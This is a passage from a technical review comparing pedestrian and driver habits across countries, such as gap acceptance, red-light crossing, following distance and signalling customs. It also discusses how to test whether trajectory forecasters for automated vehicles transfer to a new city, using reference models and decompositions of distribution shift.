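| Median wait before crossing | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Median gap accepted, alone | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Middle half of accepted gaps, alone | 4.5–7.5 s | 5.5–7.5 s |
| Median gap accepted, with a risky leader | 5.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Middle half of accepted gaps, with a risky leader | 4.0–7.0 s | 4.5–7.5 s |

When people crossed alone, the median accepted gap was the same in Germany and Japan, but short gaps made up a larger share of those accepted in Germany. A quarter of the gaps German participants accepted were 4.5 seconds or shorter, compared with 5.5 seconds or shorter in Japan. The means differed only slightly. Among people who had let more than five gaps pass, the mean accepted gap was between 5.4 and 5.8 seconds in Germany and between 5.8 and 6.2 seconds in Japan. Among people who had waited equally long, the means were about 0.2 seconds apart.

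A small increase in the shortest gap people will accept can make them wait much longer. If gaps are spread evenly from 2.5 to 8.5 seconds, someone who refuses any gap under 4.5 seconds can use two-thirds of the gaps in a lane. Someone who refuses any gap under 5.5 seconds can use half of them, and must also wait for a suitable gap in the other lane at the same moment. Waits also varied much more in Japan, where the middle half spanned 10.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 in Germany.

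The virtual pedestrians came in groups of one to three, and their leader crossed in either a risky 4-second gap or a safe 6.5-second gap. The risky leader lowered the median accepted gap in Germany from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds but left the Japanese median unchanged. Some participants in Japan still responded to the risky leader, since the lower quartile of their accepted gaps fell by a full second, from 5.5 to 4.5, compared with half a second in Germany. The risky leader shifted the whole German distribution, but in Japan it mainly affected people who were already willing to take shorter gaps. With the safe leader, at least half of the accepted gaps in each country were the same 6.5-second gap that the leader took.

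It is not clear whether the virtual cars in Tokyo kept to the left, as real ones do there. Zhang and colleagues do not mention mirroring the street, and in one of their examples the car in the near lane comes from the pedestrian's left, as it would where people drive on the right. Hell and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment, had argued earlier that the side cars drive on should not affect pedestrians, because what matters to them is which lane is near and which is far. However, if the street was not mirrored, the unfamiliar direction of traffic could explain some of the longer waits in Tokyo.

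Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with participants from the same age range, found similar results and attributed the differences to culture. Matching ages rules out age as the explanation, but the differences could also come from which side of the road people drive on, participants' experience with headsets or how each laboratory recruited its volunteers.

Countries also differed much less on the virtual street than on real ones. In the field, the thresholds in Strasbourg and Inuyama were 7 seconds apart, while the average gaps in the experiment differed by less than half a second. The experiment could not have reproduced Inuyama's 16-second threshold, because its longest gap was 8.5 seconds. Anyone who needed 16 seconds would never have crossed, but participants in Tokyo did, usually in gaps of about 6.5 seconds. Either the slower cars and the absence of danger made them bolder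 than they would be on a real street, or the field study measured something other than the shortest gap people would accept.

### Crossing lane by lane, and evidence from poorer countries

In much of the world, pedestrians cross one lane at a time instead of waiting for a gap that covers the whole road. They step into a gap in the nearest lane, slow down or stand on the lane line, and move on when the next lane clears. Traffic researchers call this a rolling crossing, and most pedestrians in the Tehran study of gap acceptance crossed this way. Crossing that road in one go required about 8 clear seconds in every lane. If the road is divided into three lanes, a pedestrian crossing one lane at a time needs less than 3 seconds in each.

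Crossing predictors forecast only whether someone will start to cross, but in a rolling crossing the person starts early and then decides again at each lane whether to continue. A predictor trained on people who walked straight across would probably predict that a pedestrian on a lane line will keep going, though she may be about to let the next car pass.

A 2011 study in China by Zhuang and Wu, which Jay and colleagues cite, looked at people crossing away from signalled intersections. It found that 66% did not check for oncoming vehicles before stepping out, and 16% did not check while crossing either. Among those who noticed an approaching vehicle after leaving the kerb, 41% stopped, 32% sped up and 11% stepped back. These last three percentages are not comparable with the hesitation rates in Strasbourg and Nagoya, because they count only people who found a vehicle coming towards them.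 The findings do suggest that, on such roads, drivers and pedestrians do much of their negotiating after the pedestrian has stepped into the road.

A country's income does not predict how often its pedestrians cross on red. Pedestrians do so far more often in Mumbai (55%) than in Nagoya (2.1%), but the rates in Strasbourg are also far higher than Nagoya's. Pelé and colleagues also cite a comparison of Beijing and Singapore that found a significant effect of culture on rule-breaking. Zhang and colleagues cite a questionnaire study by Solmazer and colleagues of pedestrians in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo, Russia and Turkey, which found that country-specific factors influence behaviour. Such questionnaires can cover countries where nobody has filmed matched crossings, but they do not measure the probability that a person will accept a given gap.

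### Why the habits differ

The French researchers favour **social approval** as the explanation. Sueur told AFP, in *French pedestrians see green light, even when it's red* (2017), that people in Japan care more about what others think, and are not more afraid of a ticket. Pelé and colleagues support this by comparing their two field studies. In the 2013 study, which recorded people who were not close to others, 67% crossed on red in France and 6.9% in Japan. In the busier 2017 sample, the rates were 41.9% and 2.1%, which is 37% lower in France and 70% lower in Japan. This suggests that being near others makes people more obedient, and that the effect is larger in Japan.

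The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two studies used different crossings and, in Japan, different cities, and the 2017 rates include people who arrived on green. Among those who arrived on red, the rates were 76.3% in France and 5.7% in Japan. If the 2013 study counted only such people, the rate in France did not fall and the rate in Japan fell by about one percentage point. In Inuyama, 93% of pedestrians waited for green even when nobody was close by, so a watching crowd cannot be the main reason they wait, though they may have learned the habit around other people.

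Conformity can also encourage risky crossing. In *How young pedestrians do explain their risky road crossing behaviors*, young people interviewed in Tehran named going along with the crowd as one of the main reasons they took risks. One said they would wait for cars to pass, but saw no point when so many others did not. Copying can therefore keep a habit in place once most people have it, as in Lewis's account of conventions, but it does not explain why Nagoya and Tehran have different habits. A general contrast between individualist Europe and collectivist Asia does not explain it either, since Hell and colleagues note that compliance varies a good deal among Asian countries.

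A pedestrian who crosses on red risks a fine of 20,000 yen (about €160) and possible criminal charges in Japan, compared with a fine of €5 to €10 in Germany. Hell and colleagues judge that penalties have only a minor effect on compliance. The fines also don't cover how long a gap pedestrians accept on roads without lights, where Sueur and colleagues still found more risk-taking in Strasbourg than in Inuyama. Nobody has tested the effect of enforcement directly, for example by comparing Japanese crossings with and without a police officer in view.

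Infrastructure probably explains some differences that researchers have attributed to culture. Field studies of signalled crossings in Japan found that pedestrians walked at 1 to 2 m/s in the first half of the road and 2.5 to 3.5 m/s in the second, while German pedestrians kept an almost constant speed. Japanese pedestrian lights have a flashing green phase, which means that people on the road should hurry and those at the kerb should not start, but German lights do not. Hell and colleagues thought culture was the more likely cause of the difference. However, on the virtual street, which had no traffic lights, people in the two countries walked at nearly the same speed, which supports the flashing light as the explanation.

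For prediction, the cause matters less than whether the model has the signal phase as an input. Hell and colleagues warn that a model trained in Japan might predict that pedestrians in Germany will clear the road sooner than they do. A model with the signal phase could learn to connect the faster walking with the flashing green, and might then transfer better.

**Learned expectations of drivers** may be important, but the studies above hardly test them. A pedestrian who is confident that an approaching car will slow down can treat a 4-second gap as a longer one. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, French participants said they felt safer in a large group because drivers could see it better. One described groups in Paris that keep crossing after the light turns red and block drivers until everyone is across. People who think this way copy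 each other for a practical reason, since each extra person makes the cars more likely to stop.

Pelé and colleagues recorded when the last car had passed, but not whether drivers slowed for people crossing on red, so their data cannot show whether those pedestrians were bold or rightly trusted drivers to slow down. In the virtual-reality experiment, cars slowed only at the zebra crossing. If German participants crossed in shorter gaps between cars because they expected drivers to brake, they should have become more careful over the trials. Comparing early and late trials would help test this explanation.

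The more cautious habit is not clearly linked to fewer deaths. Pelé and colleagues cite 5.5 road deaths per 100,000 people a year in France and 4.7 in Japan, with pedestrians making up about 30% of those deaths in both countries. They take this as a sign that neither convention is better. But death rates also depend on how much people walk, how old they are and how fast cars drive, so they are a poor measure of which way of crossing is safer.

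### Variation within one country

Differences within a country can be as large as the differences between countries. In the 2013 study, Japanese women needed a gap of 19 seconds and Japanese men 11, according to Hell and colleagues. That 8-second difference is larger than the 7-second difference between Strasbourg and Inuyama. In the virtual-reality experiment, the middle half of the gaps that Germans accepted when alone spanned 3 seconds, while the countries' averages differed by less than half a second. Knowing a pedestrian's country would therefore help very little in predicting whether she will take a particular gap.

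Countries differ more clearly in how often pedestrians cross on red, at least when Japan is part of the comparison. In the studies that Hell and colleagues review, violation rates are 2% to 7% in Japan and 32% to 67% in France. Rates in Germany range from about 6% to 39%, and much of that spread comes from the layout of the road. At German crossings with an island in the middle, 3.1% of pedestrians crossed the first half on red and 39% crossed the second half on red. A prediction model trained only on the first half would badly underestimate violations on the second.

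Crossing behaviour may also differ between neighbourhoods and communities. Pelé and colleagues cite research in which ultra-Orthodox pedestrians broke crossing rules more often than secular ones. A prediction model tested in one district of a new city could therefore perform differently in another.

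## How drivers yield, follow and merge in different places

Pedestrians decide when to cross partly by what they expect drivers to do, and drivers rely on similar expectations of one another when they merge. Drivers differ in how often they yield, how closely they follow, which gaps they take when turning or merging, how often they change lanes, and how they use the horn and headlights. These habits can vary separately, though people often sum them up by calling a city's drivers assertive or timid.

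*Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) compared 242 drivers from each of six countries, matched for age and sex. On the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, drivers rated how often they had done certain things in the past year, from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time). The averages below are adjusted for age, sex and annual mileage.

| | Finland | Britain | Netherlands | Greece | Turkey | Iran |
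|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding the horn in annoyance | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 2.39 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| Forcing a way out of a junction | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Following closely | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Pushing in at the last minute | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Overtaking a slow driver on the inside | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
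| Speeding on a motorway | 2.16 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

No country's drivers were the most assertive on every measure. Finnish drivers were the least likely to force their way out of a junction but reported the most close following. British drivers forced their way out most often but used the horn fairly little. Country accounted for 12% of the variation in horn use and about 6% each for forcing a way out and close following, so most of the variation was between drivers in the same country.

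Drivers may also judge themselves by local standards. Turkish drivers reported the least speeding on motorways, but Özkan and colleagues point out that traffic on many Turkish roads moves much faster than the limit, so drivers may not regard their speed as a serious offence. The samples also differed, as research assistants in Iran recruited partly through acquaintances, while the Greek drivers came from households on Crete.

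### Yielding to pedestrians

Pedestrians have priority at marked crossings between junctions, but many drivers do not yield, especially to small groups, according to research reviewed in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*. Some drivers accelerate to discourage people from stepping out. Others don't know the rule, or misjudge whether the pedestrian intends to cross.

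Group size complicates comparisons between cities. Drivers yield more often to larger groups, so even if drivers in two cities respond to any given group in the same way, the city with more crowded crossings will have the higher yielding rate. For a prediction model that takes group size as an input, the difference in group sizes is a covariate shift.

*A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* cites observations at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited until the vehicles stopped and 18% until they slowed down. The combined 64% is a share of pedestrians, so it can't be compared directly with the 20% of drivers who yielded in the Tehran study. If each driver independently has a 20% chance of yielding, a pedestrian who waits while up to five cars approach has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance that one of them will yield. Drivers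 with the same habits could have produced both figures.

Pedestrians also influence how often drivers yield. The same focus-group study cites evidence that drivers approach a crossing faster and brake less gradually when they haven't made eye contact with the person waiting. Yielding rates may therefore differ between two cities partly because pedestrians in one look at drivers more often.

### Following distance

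Official standards for time headway differ between countries. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers who keep less than 0.9, while Swedish police use a threshold of 1 second, according to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The same study fitted a curve to the headways in 1,341 car-following events from NGSIM, a public set of US traffic recordings made with cameras on buildings. The curve peaks at about 1.3 seconds and implies that about 65% of headways were shorter than the German recommendation and about 11% were short enough for a fine in Germany.

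These percentages compare American habits with German rules, so they can't show that Americans follow more closely than Germans do. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing simulated German motorways with a following gap of 1.6 seconds, slightly less than the official advice.

The choice of average also matters. In the curve for the American data, the most common headway is 1.3 seconds, the median is 1.5 and the mean is 1.7. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives 1.42 seconds for highway driving, but that is the mean of each driver's average headway. Comparing the most common headway in one country with the mean in another could show a 0.4-second difference even if the two populations were identical.

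### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber and colleagues developed the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates how a driver speeds up or slows down behind another vehicle. The driver's acceleration is

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the driver's speed and s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, from bumper to bumper. The gap the driver wants is

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)),

where Δv is how fast the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The model has five main parameters, and the values in brackets are those that Treiber and colleagues used:

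- v₀ is the desired speed, which the driver would choose on an empty road (120 km/h).
- T is the time headway the driver tries to keep (1.6 seconds). The model applies it to the gap between bumpers, so it leaves out the length of the car.
- s₀ is the minimum gap, which the driver keeps in stationary traffic.
- a is the acceleration from a standstill on an empty road (0.73 m/s²).
- b is the rate at which the driver is comfortable braking (1.67 m/s²).

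On an empty road the gap s is very large, so the last term in the acceleration formula is close to zero and the driver accelerates towards v₀. As the gap shrinks, that term grows until the driver starts to brake. The Δv term in s* makes the driver brake earlier when approaching a slower vehicle.

Suppose two cars are driving steadily at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, in a queue on a motorway. Their speeds are equal and neither is accelerating, so the equations simplify to

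s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴).

With a minimum gap of 2 metres and a desired speed of 120 km/h, a headway of 1.6 seconds gives a gap of (2 + 22.2)/0.985 = 24.6 metres. With nothing else changed, a headway of 1.2 seconds gives (2 + 16.7)/0.985 = 19.0 metres. The driver with the shorter headway follows 5.6 metres closer, slightly more than a car length.

An engineer may set the headway T to 1.6 seconds for one city, then use the model in another where drivers keep 1.2 seconds. For a driver holding a steady 19-metre gap, the model predicts braking at about 0.5 m/s², and after three seconds the predicted position is about a metre too far back. This displacement error is small, but the wrong headway could cause more trouble for a planner that needs to merge. If the planner waits for a 24-metre gap in a queue where most drivers leave 19 metres, it may wait a long time.

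Speed limits can make one group of drivers look more cautious than another. At 50 km/h, the model gives a gap of 25.9 metres for the drivers with the 1.2-second headway if they are on a road where they want to drive at only 60 km/h. It gives 24.6 metres for drivers with a 1.6-second headway who want to drive at 120 km/h. A researcher who compared only these distances would wrongly conclude that the first group was more cautious.

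Traffic density determines the average gap between cars, whatever the drivers' habits. At 40 cars per kilometre in a lane, each car has 25 metres of road, so if cars are 5 metres long, the average gap is 20 metres. Drivers' habits affect their speed instead. In the model, drivers with a 1.2-second headway travel at about 53 km/h at this density, while those with a 1.6-second headway travel at about 40 km/h. Two cities can therefore have the same following distances at rush hour even though their drivers behave differently, and researchers need speeds as well as distances to detect the difference.

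A fitted value of T reflects driving conditions as well as habit. Treiber and colleagues suggest that drivers keep longer headways on curves, on narrow or dangerous stretches and in poor visibility. Wang and colleagues report that earlier work with nuPlan, a dataset from the United States and Singapore, calibrated models built on these equations city by city. Such calibration may therefore capture differences in roads as well as in drivers.

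Different definitions of following time can cause a further mismatch. In the 50 km/h example, a driver with T = 1.6 seconds passes a fixed point 2.1 seconds after the car ahead, because that interval also includes the time taken to cover the 5-metre length of a car and the 2-metre minimum gap. Comparing T from one country with the full interval from another could therefore produce an apparent difference of half a second.

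### Turning, merging and changing lanes

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) used drones and traffic cameras to record about 40,000 vehicles over 16.5 hours in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, where people drive on the right. *INTERACTION Dataset* includes one roundabout each from the United States, Germany and China where entering drivers must give way to those already inside. It also includes a German and a Chinese zipper merge, where cars from two lanes take turns.

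The sites are only partly matched across countries. About 24 vehicles a minute used the American roundabout, 20 the German one and 9 the Chinese one, so drivers faced different numbers of gaps. The German zipper merge is on a city street, while the Chinese one is at a motorway entrance. Zhan and colleagues chose busy places and rush hours to capture drivers competing for space, so the recordings probably show more forceful driving than is typical in any of these countries.

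*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) used part of this dataset to compare drivers entering roundabouts. The researchers assumed that each driver weighs three aims: making progress, disturbing the other driver as little as possible (courtesy), and keeping the other car's next move predictable (confidence). An algorithm tried many combinations of weights and favoured those that best explained the driver's recent path. Drivers who braked to let the other car through scored high on courtesy, while those who entered at speed behind a circulating car, trusting it to keep moving, scored high on confidence.

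| Drivers entering the roundabout | Pairs of cars | Progress | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, stop signs | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| United States, yield signs | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

At the two American roundabouts, courtesy was 18 percentage points higher where drivers faced stop signs than where they faced yield signs, which gives an idea of the effect of the law. At the two roundabouts with yield signs, courtesy was 17 points lower in Germany than in the United States. The sign therefore made about as much difference as the country, although the roundabout with stop signs was also busier, at 36 vehicles a minute. Drivers already inside the roundabout behaved similarly in the two countries.

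The researchers attribute the difference between Germany and the United States to culture, but they had about 25 pairs of cars from a single roundabout in each country, so a few unusual drivers or the shape of the entrances could explain much of the difference. German drivers may also have entered close behind other cars because they expected other drivers to behave predictably, so high confidence is not necessarily aggression. The weights don't measure how many seconds of gap drivers accepted, but engineers could estimate this from the same recordings with the methods researchers use for pedestrians.

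Drivers in different countries may also expect different things of a car joining a motorway. Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, used a driving simulator to study how people in Germany and the United Kingdom judge changes of speed at a slip road. Participants in the UK mostly expected the joining car to accelerate, and slowing down was the second most common expectation. Participants in Germany clearly preferred it to slow down, according to a summary by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*. An automated car that brakes on a British slip road could confuse the driver behind even if it breaks no rule. The study measured what people wanted in a simulator, though, and they may drive differently themselves.

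Dong and colleagues write that drivers on main roads in China commonly slow down, even when they have priority, to let cars in from side roads, while North American drivers seldom do. They give no figures. If they are right, a planner trained on North American driving might miss openings that Chinese drivers offer.

Evidence on lane changes is weaker still. The same review describes frequent lane changes and close driving in Italy and Greece, and long distances between vehicles in the United States and Australia, but again gives no counts. The questionnaire and the American recordings don't fit this description well. In the questionnaire, Greek drivers reported pushing in at the last minute less often than drivers in any of the other five countries. In the American recordings, about two-thirds of headways were below the 1.8 seconds recommended in Germany.

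A fair comparison of lane changing would count changes per kilometre driven on roads with the same number of lanes and mix of fast and slow vehicles, and similar traffic density. Drivers often change lanes to pass slower vehicles, so a motorway with many lorries will have more lane changes than one without, whatever the local habits.

### Horns, headlights and local customs

According to Dong and colleagues, two quick flashes of a car's lights can mean thanks or an offer to yield in Hungary, a warning in Italy, and an intention to overtake or change lanes in Germany. In Japan they often express an apology or gratitude. When an automated car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car, a flash from that car may mean that the driver is about to slow down in Budapest, but that they won't slow down in Rome. This is a conditional shift, because the same signal leads to different behaviour.

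These meanings are uncertain because Dong and colleagues drew partly on blogs and expert opinion, and found very few scientific studies of light signals or gestures. Their list also seems to mix headlights with hazard lights, since the British entry describes drivers warning that their own car has a problem. Customs can also vary within a country. For example, drivers in some parts of Italy may flash their high beams as a greeting or thanks.

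A planner could avoid relying on these meanings by ignoring the flash and waiting for the other car to slow down, though this would add some delay. It would lose very little by doing this at pedestrian crossings, where fewer than 1% of vehicles gave pedestrians any such indication that they could cross, according to a finding cited in the focus-group study.

Drivers also use the horn differently in different places. Greek drivers reported sounding it in annoyance more than twice as often as Finnish drivers on the questionnaire's scale, but Özkan and colleagues warn that honking clearly signals aggression in Scandinavia, whereas drivers in southern Europe and Iran also use it for messages such as thanks. Dong and colleagues report frequent honking in India, Thailand and Vietnam, where it can be a greeting or a warning. An automated car that treated every horn as a sign of danger would brake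 needlessly there.

Part of the difference is legal. Drivers in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries may use the horn only as a warning. Swedish drivers must keep their headlights on during the day, so lit headlights there don't indicate what a driver intends to do. Dong and colleagues also report that many drivers in Brazil do not use turn signals for lane changes or turns, and that signalling is less common on South Korean highways. A prediction model trained where most drivers signal may learn that a car with no indicator on will stay in its lane, and would then miss many lane changes in Brazil and on South Korean highways.

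In Pittsburgh, in the United States, the first driver waiting to turn left at a traffic light sometimes goes as soon as it turns green, before the oncoming cars set off, and oncoming drivers often pause to allow it. Residents call this the Pittsburgh left. The law gives the oncoming cars priority, and a prediction model trained elsewhere would predict that the turning car will wait. A planner that had learned the custom in Pittsburgh might make a more dangerous mistake in another city, turning in front of an oncoming driver who had never heard of it.

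To measure this custom, researchers would have to count only the green phases that begin with a left-turning car facing an oncoming one. Otherwise, drivers at a junction with few left turns would appear polite only because the custom had fewer chances to occur.

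## How to test whether a forecaster works in a new city

Different habits in a new city matter to an engineer only if they make the forecaster worse. To find out, the engineer converts recordings from the source and target cities into one format, keeps the whole target city out of training, and runs the source-trained model there without adapting it, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. The engineer also trains a reference model on recordings from the target city and scores both models on the same target scenes:

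transfer gap = error of the source-trained model − error of the reference model.

A gap near zero means that training on local recordings would not have improved the forecasts. Both models may still be poor.

### One format for both cities

Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are two large public collections of driving in American cities. In Argoverse 2, a forecaster gets 5 seconds of past movement and predicts the next 6, while in Waymo it gets 1.1 seconds and predicts the next 8. Forecasts are scored for one road user per scene in Argoverse 2 and up to eight in Waymo. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave models 5 seconds of the past in both datasets and scored the next 4.1, the rest of a 9.1-second Waymo clip. They scored one road user per scene and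 left out lane boundaries because Waymo does not mark them at junctions.

Converting datasets to a common format can change how hard the prediction task is. The organisers of both datasets picked scenes in which someone brakes, turns or accelerates. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, suspect that lengthening Waymo's history to 5 seconds moved some of these manoeuvres out of the future the model must predict and into the history it is given.

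### Holding out whole cities

If an engineer splits recordings at random, clips from the same junctions end up in both the training and test data. Both sets then share cameras, maps, streets and selection rules, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a new city. Keeping the whole target city out of the training data avoids this. The engineer should also choose the model's settings without looking at the target test scenes. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models under new conditions, does this with a separate validation set from places that are in neither the training nor the test data.

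The public dataset nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, and its standard split puts both cities in training and test data. *CityGen* (2026) instead trains on the Singapore scenes and tests on the Boston ones, and uses a model trained on the full dataset as an approximate upper limit. Such a model must not train on the Boston scenes used for testing, or the test will overstate its accuracy.

Splitting one dataset by city keeps the recording method roughly constant, but it doesn't isolate differences in people's habits. Boston and Singapore, for example, drive on opposite sides of the road, and their road layouts also differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) contrasts Boston's grid with Singapore's curved intersections.

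### Why the test needs a reference model

Behaviour is harder to predict in some cities than in others. *WILDS* gives an example from farming, where wheat grows more densely in some regions and is harder for a model to detect there. A model will score badly in those regions whether it was trained on local photographs or on photographs from elsewhere.

Two studies by Yao and colleagues show that a comparison without a reference model can be misleading. The table gives the average displacement error of EP-Q, a small model, counting only its most likely path.

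| | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
| Trained on Waymo | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

Reading down the columns gives the transfer gaps, which are almost equal at 0.32 metres on Waymo and 0.30 metres on Argoverse 2. Reading along the rows makes the model trained on Argoverse 2 seem to transfer perfectly, because its error falls slightly on Waymo. It makes the model trained on Waymo seem to fail, because its error rises by 0.64 metres on Argoverse 2. Most of this apparent difference arises because Waymo scenes are easier to predict in this format.

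These gaps are approximate. The Waymo training set had about 472,000 scenes and the Argoverse 2 set had about 200,000, so the model trained on Waymo had an advantage in both columns. With equal amounts of data, the gap on Waymo would probably be smaller and the gap on Argoverse 2 larger. The models also trained on different prediction horizons, 6 seconds for Argoverse 2 and 4.1 seconds for Waymo.

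Engineers entering a new city rarely have enough local data to train a reference model on as much data as the source-trained model had. One solution that *WILDS* recommends is to replace part of the source training data with target data, keeping the total the same. The resulting model has to fit both places, so it may do worse in the new city than one trained only on target data, which would make the gap between the reference and source-trained models look too small. A reference model trained on a few days of local driving could even do worse than the source-trained model, but the negative gap would not show that people in the two cities behave alike.

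Sometimes the reference model shows that the change of location did not cause the low accuracy. *WILDS* also tested models that predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. Accuracy varied widely between locations, but training a model specifically on the locations with the lowest accuracy did not help, probably because their data were noisier.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing their closed-loop realism scores directly across cities, because the scores depend on the city.

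Training a reference model for every possible city takes a lot of work. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) propose an easier check in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained one network to represent scenes from 24 datasets and measured how far apart the datasets were in that representation. Across 552 pairs of training and test datasets, forecasting error tended to be larger when the two datasets were farther apart (rank correlation 0.81). The ratio of average speeds alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the error. But they compared distance with the raw error on the test dataset, not with the transfer gap, so part of the correlation may come from some datasets being harder for any model.

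### Two invented cities

Suppose the chance that a pedestrian takes a gap in traffic follows the logistic curve used to estimate critical gaps, with a slope of 1.5 per second. The critical gap is 5 seconds in city A and 6.5 seconds in city B. At a gap of 5.5 seconds, a model trained in A that has learned A's curve exactly gives a 0.68 probability of crossing. In B the true probability is 0.18, so the model predicts a crossing when the pedestrian will usually wait.

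| Gap | Share of gaps, light traffic | Share of gaps, dense traffic | Chance of crossing in A | Chance of crossing in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 10% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 4.5 s | 15% | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 5.5 s | 20% | 15% | 68% | 18% |
| 6.5 s | 25% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 7.5 s | 30% | 5% | 98% | 82% |

The engineer trains the model in light traffic in A, then tests it in a place with A's habits but dense traffic, and in light traffic in B. An error here means the model gave the actual outcome a probability below one half.

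| | A, light traffic | A's habits, dense traffic | B, light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps that pedestrians take | 71% | 38% | 41% |
| Average forecast of A's model | 71% | 38% | 71% |
| Errors by A's model | 15% | 19% | 35% |
| Errors by a model trained there | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| Transfer gap | 0 | 0 | 13 points |

In dense traffic, the share of gaps that pedestrians take falls by almost half, but every probability the model gives is still correct. Its error rate rises from 15% to 19% only because more gaps are close to 5 seconds, where people's choices are hardest to predict. A model trained on dense traffic would make just as many errors.

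This would not hold if density changed what people accept, as it seemed to in Tehran. The model would then need density as an input.

### Finding the cause of a drop

The simplest check is to drive the new vehicle through the source city and score the old model on its recordings, which changes the camera but not the city. If errors rise from 10% to 14% there, and reach 24% in the target city with the same vehicle, the camera probably accounts for about 4 points and differences between the cities for about 10. Cameras matter especially for models that take video. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, found that the height of pedestrians in pixels varied between the datasets they compared. Another check is to keep the recording method and change the city, as Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) did in *UniTraj*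 with cities from nuPlan.

**Matched situations** help to separate habits from traffic and roads. The engineer compares the model's errors only in situations that occur in both cities, such as a 5-second gap on a two-lane road with cars at 30 km/h. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a formula. Let R_A(x) and R_B(x) be the model's average error in situation x in each city, and let S be a mix of situations common to both. Writing E_A for an average over A's situations, and E_B and E_S likewise,

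E_B[R_B] − E_A[R_A] = (E_S[R_A] − E_A[R_A]) + E_S[R_B − R_A] + (E_B[R_B] − E_S[R_B]).

The middle term is the conditional shift, and the two outer terms are the covariate shift. To build S, Cai and colleagues weight each situation by ab/(a + b), where a and b are how common it is in A and B, so a situation that never occurs in one of the cities gets no weight. In practice, they train a classifier to predict which city a situation came from and calculate the weights from its predictions.

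In the invented example, moving from light to dense traffic adds 4 points of error, all from covariate shift. Moving from A to B in light traffic adds 20 points, all from conditional shift, because the traffic gaps are the same. Retraining on data from B would remove 13 of those 20 points, which are the transfer gap. The other 7 would remain because pedestrians in B are evenly split at 6.5 seconds, one of the most common gaps. The formula therefore identifies the type of shift, and comparison with the reference model shows how much of the added error local data could remove.

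A forecaster can do well on average across matched situations and very badly in a few of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that first searches for subgroups with a large drop in performance, then for the variables that explain the drop. One such subgroup might be pedestrians at crossings without signals.

Engineers can also split errors by manoeuvre, because most vehicles in the recordings go straight and their errors dominate the average. If the model fails only on turns across oncoming traffic, the cause may be a local rule or custom. *HetroD* (2026), a drone dataset of mixed traffic, splits its scores by type of road user and by time to collision (how soon two road users would collide if neither changed course). Errors were largest when the time to collision was under 2 seconds and smallest when it was over 4 seconds.

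**Residuals against gap size** show which gap lengths a crossing predictor gets wrong. The residual is the share of pedestrians who crossed minus the average forecast, calculated separately for each gap length. For A's model in dense traffic, the residual is zero at every gap length. In B, it is −50 percentage points at 5.5 seconds, −16 at 7.5 and between −10 and 0 at 3.5. Forecasts that are too high around the critical gap but nearly right at the extremes are typical of a population that needs longer gaps.

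Two other causes can produce much the same pattern. One is measurement error. If the new vehicle overestimates every gap by 30%, a true gap of 5 seconds is measured as 6.5, and A's model gives a 90% chance of crossing even though only half of A's pedestrians would cross at 5 seconds. Measuring the gaps separately with a roadside camera would reveal the error.

The other cause is the selection of clips. Suppose pedestrians in both cities have a critical gap of 6.5 seconds, but the people who built A's dataset kept every crossing and only one in 9.5 of the gaps that pedestrians let pass. The odds of crossing in the dataset would be 9.5 times too high at every gap length, which at 5.5 seconds turns an 18% chance into 68%. The model would learn exactly the curve with a critical gap of 5 seconds, and an engineer would see a 1.5-second cultural difference between two identical populations. Selection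 this uneven is plausible, since in JAAD, a public set of crossing clips, the share of pedestrians who cross is 62% or 19% depending on which people the researchers include.

### Calibration

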